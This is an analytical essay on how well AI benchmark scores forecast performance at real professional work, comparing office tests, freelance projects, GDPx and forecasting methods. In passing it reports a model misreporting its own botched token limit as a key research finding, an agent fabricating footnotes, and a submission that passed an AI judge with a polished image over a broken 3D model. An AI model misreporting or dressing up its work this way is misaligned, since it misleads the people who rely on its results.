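To find out how looping affected Astra, OpenAI would have to train at least one more model. It would have the same depth as Astra but separate parameters for every layer, and it would be trained on the same pretraining text, fine-tuning examples and reinforcement-learning tasks. Researchers would then test both models with the same harness and effort setting. Since the unlooped model would have more parameters than Astra, they would also need a smaller unlooped model with as many parameters as Astra to see how much the extra depth helped.

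Researchers would have to tune settings such as the learning rate separately for each design, because settings that suit an ordinary transformer can be poor for a looped one. Zhu and colleagues, for example, found that Ouro needed smaller learning rates. Researchers would also have to repeat the training from different random starting points, because otherwise they couldn't tell a real difference of two or three points, like some of those between Sol and Astra, from chance.

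Another version could keep separate layers but train them to resemble one another, as Saunshi and colleagues did. If it reasoned as well as the looped model, developers could get the benefit by changing the training objective instead of the architecture.

Such tests take little compute at a small scale. Schwethelm and colleagues estimate that about 20 runs, using 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, are enough to compare a new looping method with an existing one. That is about a thirtieth of the estimated compute for Saunshi and colleagues' single 24-layer model.

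However, models this small can't write a coherent 10,000-word explanation or maintain a large program, whichever architecture they use. The controlled experiments on looping mostly measure short answers, so they provide little evidence about the skills in which today's best models fall short of professionals. To test those skills, researchers would need models large enough to do the work at least moderately well, and would then have to measure whether looping narrows the gap between those skills and mathematics.

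## How well do benchmark scores forecast performance at real work?

Benchmark scores usually distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but they poorly predict how much real work either can do. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). But Hong found that Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable when Epoch AI graded both by hand on tasks from its own office. Astra came first on a different set of professional tasks that month.

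### Epoch's own office work

Hong and colleagues chose tasks that Epoch's employees do regularly and wrote a rubric for each, listing what a human employee would have to get right. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The models also had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score among six models, at 65%.

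The models may have met mostly the easier items, so that average doesn't mean 65% of the work is automated. They could suggest promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about those models. Even if much of the experiment was sound, anyone who relied on that finding would have been misled.

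Fable 5.1 had trouble with graphic design. Although it had many examples of Epoch's style, it crammed too much information into one graph, whereas Epoch's designer produced a simple one. The models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

Hong and colleagues dropped the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates this step. Dropping tasks that models have mastered makes progress look slower than it is. If a model scored 65% on five tasks and 100% on a sixth, its average would be 71%, but dropping the sixth task would lower the average to 65%.

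In the November tests, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center, but fell short of the employee standard. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) dates the second report to 17 November, three weeks after the first. If the two sets of averages are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points between the reports, while OpenAI's did not change. A forecaster using only the general index would have expected the two companies' newest models to do about equally well.

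### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent can complete a paid freelance project, such as an animated advertisement or a floor plan. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the evaluators consider the AI's work at least as good.

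When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the 240 projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in the following summer's update, though the newsletter Import AI (2026) gave 16.1% in July. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best agent's total therefore rose from 6 projects to 99 in just over a year.

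Some of that progress came from changes in how the models were run. For the summer update, the Center for AI Safety used stronger harnesses, gave agents up to 24 hours per project, and added a second agent that criticized the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. An employer could pay for the same setup, so the results are relevant to automation, but they don't show how much the models improved on their own.

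Even Fable 5's better work had obvious faults. It redesigned an engagement ring far better than earlier models had, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety displays three of Fable 5's projects, and a client wouldn't have accepted any of them as finished.

The Center also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its results for four older models matched the human rate of 3.3%, then used it on two newer ones:

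| Model | Human evaluators (%) | AI judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 | 17.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 | 18.8 |

The judge still ranked the models much as humans did, with a correlation of 0.90, but it made the newer models look two to three times as successful as they were. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, while its 3D model was misshapen. The judge would have had to open and inspect the 3D file to catch this. Current agents are weak at this kind of computer use, so an AI judge tends to miss faults caused by the same weakness in the model it is grading.

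### Professional tasks chosen to be hard

GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and research on improving AI. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) say they chose fields in which they expect the strongest models to be most valuable and left out others, such as government and real estate. When the benchmark launched in early November, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%.

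The leading model varied by field. Opus 5.5 was best at chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading, while GPT-6 Astra was best at materials science and AI research. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was best at biology and narrowly led in software engineering. In law and finance, nearly every model scored zero.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that by the end of the month, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had 16.4%. If every task counts equally, the gap is about six tasks, which could easily be chance. Safety rules also explain part of the gap. Both companies' models sometimes refuse tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, or a safety filter blocks the task. This lowers the models' scores even if they have the skill.

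These low scores don't measure what share of professional work AI can do, because the designers wanted tasks that current models usually fail. Easier tasks from the same professions would have given higher scores. The results are more useful for comparing models, and they rank the two leading models in the opposite order from Epoch's office tests. Epoch's tests mostly cover one research organization's work, so an engineering company might learn more from GDPx.

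### Why one weak skill matters

A high average can hide the one skill that makes a model fail at a job. Suppose a job requires five skills, and a model succeeds at four of them 95% of the time and at the fifth 40% of the time. Its average is

(4 × 95% + 40%) / 5 = 84%

If the job succeeds only when all five parts do, and they fail independently, the chance of success is

0.95⁴ × 0.40 ≈ 0.33

So a model with an average of 84% completes only a third of the jobs if its failures are independent. If they aren't, the share can range from 20%, when no two failures fall on the same job, to at most 40%, because the fifth skill fails in the other 60%.

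Improving the four strong skills to 99% would raise the chance of success to only 38%. Improving the weak one to 90% would raise it to 73%, although the average would go up by just ten points. Automation can therefore seem to stall while benchmark scores rise, then advance quickly when the last weak skill improves. If a person does the weak part without mistakes, the success rate is 81%, so a model may be a very useful assistant long before it can do the job alone.

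Models show a similar gap between partial and complete success on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects in which they have to work through thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the grading criteria but met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. No model met even half of the criteria on 31 of the 91 tasks. The headline rating from Artificial Analysis (2026) combines the share of criteria met with ratings for analysis and presentation, so it doesn't show how rarely models meet all the criteria.

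The product applies only to skills that a job can't do without. An editor may accept a report with one dull paragraph, and strong analysis can make up for an ugly chart.

### Task length in different fields

METR's time horizon measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Anson Ho's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports METR's finding that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than its main horizons, which come mostly from software tasks. But the computer-use horizons have grown at about the same rate, doubling roughly twice a year.

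If task horizons double twice a year, computer use is about 2.7 to 3.3 years behind software, because a 40- to 100-fold gap takes about 5.3 to 6.6 doublings to close. At that rate, a model that can handle five-hour software tasks and three-minute computer tasks today should handle 20-hour software tasks and 12-minute computer tasks in a year. The absolute gap widens even though both horizons quadruple.

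The shorter horizon matters more for someone who wants to automate a job that mixes programming with clicking through websites. When Ho asked agents to copy an article from Google Docs to the publishing platform Substack, for example, ChatGPT's agent transferred the main text but made up the footnotes. Epoch's staff usually need about two hours to publish an article on Substack and Epoch's own site, far longer than three minutes.

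In some fields, how long a task takes people doesn't predict how hard it is for models. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates stay flat or rise slightly as projects take people longer. The Center for AI Safety cites transcribing music and testing a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly but models can't, while models finish some digital art and coding work in minutes that would take a person hours. A forecast that a model will soon manage eight-hour projects therefore does little to predict its performance on a mixed set of tasks like this.

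### Extrapolating a single index

The simplest forecast extends the trend in a general index such as the ECI, which has been rising by about 14 points a year at the frontier. At that rate, Fable 5.2's score of 174 would lead to about 188 in November 2027. But an employer can't use this forecast without knowing how the score relates to its own work.

The Remote Labor Index offers a rough way to connect benchmark scores to real work. Fable 5.2's ECI is five points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, and its automation rate is 41%, compared with 21% for Astra. If the automation rate follows the same S-shaped curve that Epoch fits to benchmarks, these two results imply a slope of about 0.19, and a model with an ECI of 188 would complete about 91% of the projects. With a slope of 0.1, it would complete 74%. The slope could easily be off by this much because it is based on only two models, from companies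 that train them differently. Another reason for doubt is that two models with nearly equal ECIs scored 17 points apart on Epoch's office tests.

The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the more basic objection that scores can rank models, but the size of the gap between two scores has no fixed meaning. Epoch's formula converts scores into evenly spaced points only by assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. Other curves can fit the data about as well and would give different spacing.

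The same essay points out that the ECI has risen in roughly a straight line while METR's time horizon has grown exponentially, and argues that both show essentially the same progress on different scales. If time horizons were proportional to ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have been a greater advance than all previous progress in AI. The argument weakens claims that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down in an absolute sense. It is less of a problem for forecasts of a particular benchmark, which need only a stable relationship between past and future scores.

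Models can also rank differently on different kinds of test. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, where people choose between two models' answers. Models with higher puzzle scores did not necessarily have higher ratings.

Even a realistic benchmark can give a misleading forecast of economic effects. OpenAI's GDPval contains tasks from many occupations, and hundreds of experts worked on it. Ho notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval soon after the benchmark's release, but the effect on the economy remained small. He attributes this to benchmarks needing clean, self-contained tasks that researchers can run and grade repeatedly, while ordinary work is messier.

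### Extrapolating each skill

A forecaster can instead follow the skill that matters, as long as somebody has measured it. The Remote Labor Index shows how much then depends on the shape of the trend. Suppose that in July 2026 someone knew only the 2.5% from October 2025 and the 15.8% for Fable 5, and wanted to predict the best rate four months later:

| Assumption about growth | Forecast for November 2026 |
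|---|---|
| The same number of percentage points each month | 22% |
| Steady movement along an S-shaped curve | 31% |
| The same percentage increase each month | 36% |

Anthropic's figure for Fable 5.2 was 41.3%, so all three forecasts would have been too low. The closest one relies on a growth rate that can't last, because it would take the index past 100% about five months later. Two data points are also very little to forecast from, especially since the harness changed between them.

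In February 2026, Ho made his forecasts for three of his own tasks, after the best agents had failed at all of them. The first was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. Claude produced a working page, but the page's predictions were often far from those of the real model. METR's trend suggested that by the end of the year AI would manage software tasks that take a person one day, but Ho thought this one would take several. He gave AI a 10% chance of success by the end of 2026 and 50% by late 2027.

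Ho had no trend to extrapolate for his second task, writing an article for Epoch's newsletter. After about 40 comments over two rounds, Claude Opus 4.5's draft still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. He gave AI a 5% chance of being able to write such an article by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by around the end of 2028. He gave it a 10% chance of being able to publish an article by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028, based partly on the trend in computer use.

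Ho expected writing to take longer than the website, even though he finds writing easier himself. One reason was that progress in writing is hard to measure. Another was that there is less money in writing than in software. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median salary of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000, so software salaries total roughly nine times as much as writing salaries. This argument bases a forecast on the training-allocation explanation, and the forecast could fail if a company invested heavily in writing.

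He also warns against adding up such forecasts to predict when a job will disappear. If AI learned to prepare good questions for a podcast, the host would still have to ask good follow-up questions during the conversation. People often discover these remaining parts of a job only after a machine has taken over the rest.

### Predicting from what a task demands

ADeLe, a method published in *Nature* in 2026, predicts a model's success on individual questions. It rates each question on 18 scales that describe what the question requires, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of a science. A model's results on rated questions show how its success rate falls as each demand rises. ADeLe compares this profile with the demands of a new question to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

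Suppose two questions both need difficult reasoning, but one also needs expert chemistry. A model that reasons well but knows little chemistry should do better on the question that needs only reasoning. A single index assigns the model the same ability for both questions, and can't distinguish between them if they come from the same benchmark.

The ADeLe Team tested the method on 15 models and measured its accuracy with AUC, as Hardy and colleagues did, so guessing would score 0.5. For new questions from familiar tasks, AUC ranged from 0.775 to 0.882 and averaged about 0.82. For tasks new to the method, it ranged from 0.732 to 0.851 and averaged about 0.80. This small drop is encouraging for anyone who wants to use benchmark results in a new setting.

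The team also compared what 14 benchmarks are said to measure with the abilities their questions require. The team's measure of agreement between the two was 40% for the best benchmark and zero for nine others. A high score on a test called "reasoning" may therefore depend largely on other abilities, so forecasters should look at the questions before relying on the name.

ADeLe has important limits as a forecasting method. It predicts how an existing model will do on a new task, so to forecast next year's models, researchers would first have to extrapolate their profiles. The 15 models tested are now old, with GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 among the strongest, and the tests used separate questions instead of projects lasting several days. The accuracy of 0.80 measures how well the method ranks questions, and a method that ranks them well can still predict a 90% chance of success where the true figure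 is 60%.

These accuracy figures can't be compared directly with the errors in the other forecasts, because extrapolating an index or a skill predicts how future models will perform, while ADeLe predicts performance on unfamiliar tasks. An employer deciding whether to use a current model would benefit more from something like ADeLe, or from a trial on its own work, but someone planning for 2028 has to rely on trends.

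### When scaling laws fail on single tasks

Scaling laws, the power laws that describe how text prediction improves with scale, predict performance on particular tasks much less reliably. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. It also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

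*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) traces part of the difficulty of forecasting benchmark scores to the multiple-choice format. A scaling law predicts the probability that a model gives to the correct text, but a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. If a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30% but raises that of a wrong answer from 15% to 35%, it will pick the wrong answer even though it has become better at predicting the correct text. Researchers would have to predict both changes to forecast the score.

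Performance at real work is even harder to forecast. A developer can calculate how much more text and computation the next model will get, but there is no single correct research plan whose probability researchers could track. Later reinforcement learning and a better harness can also change performance without any change in pretraining.

### From coding to research judgement

In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This forecast depends on how far progress spreads from coding to other skills. Before the update, even the author who expected such AI soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before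 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

A researcher has to choose a question, design an experiment, write the code and decide what the result means. Suppose coding takes up a share f of a project's time and AI makes it s times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

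1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

If coding takes 60% of research time and becomes ten times as fast, research speeds up by a factor of about 2.2. Even instant coding would raise that factor only to 2.5. A company could measure a real increase in research speed that came entirely from coding, and the increase would level off unless AI also got better at the rest of the work. To replace the best researchers, AI would have to do the rest at least as well as they do.

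Epoch's results give reasons to doubt that judgement is keeping up. In Astra's experiment with the token limit, the code ran but the conclusion was wrong. The models also tended to reuse ideas and keep their first attempts, which would be serious faults in a researcher. However, Fable 5.2's average of 82% included research tasks, and its lead over the models in the October tests suggests that these skills can improve quickly too.

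Faster coding may also make up for some poor judgement. A company that can build ten experiments in the time it once took to build one can try more of its doubtful ideas, if it has enough computing power to run them. But someone still has to notice when a result comes from a mistake in the setup, and with more experiments there are more results to check.
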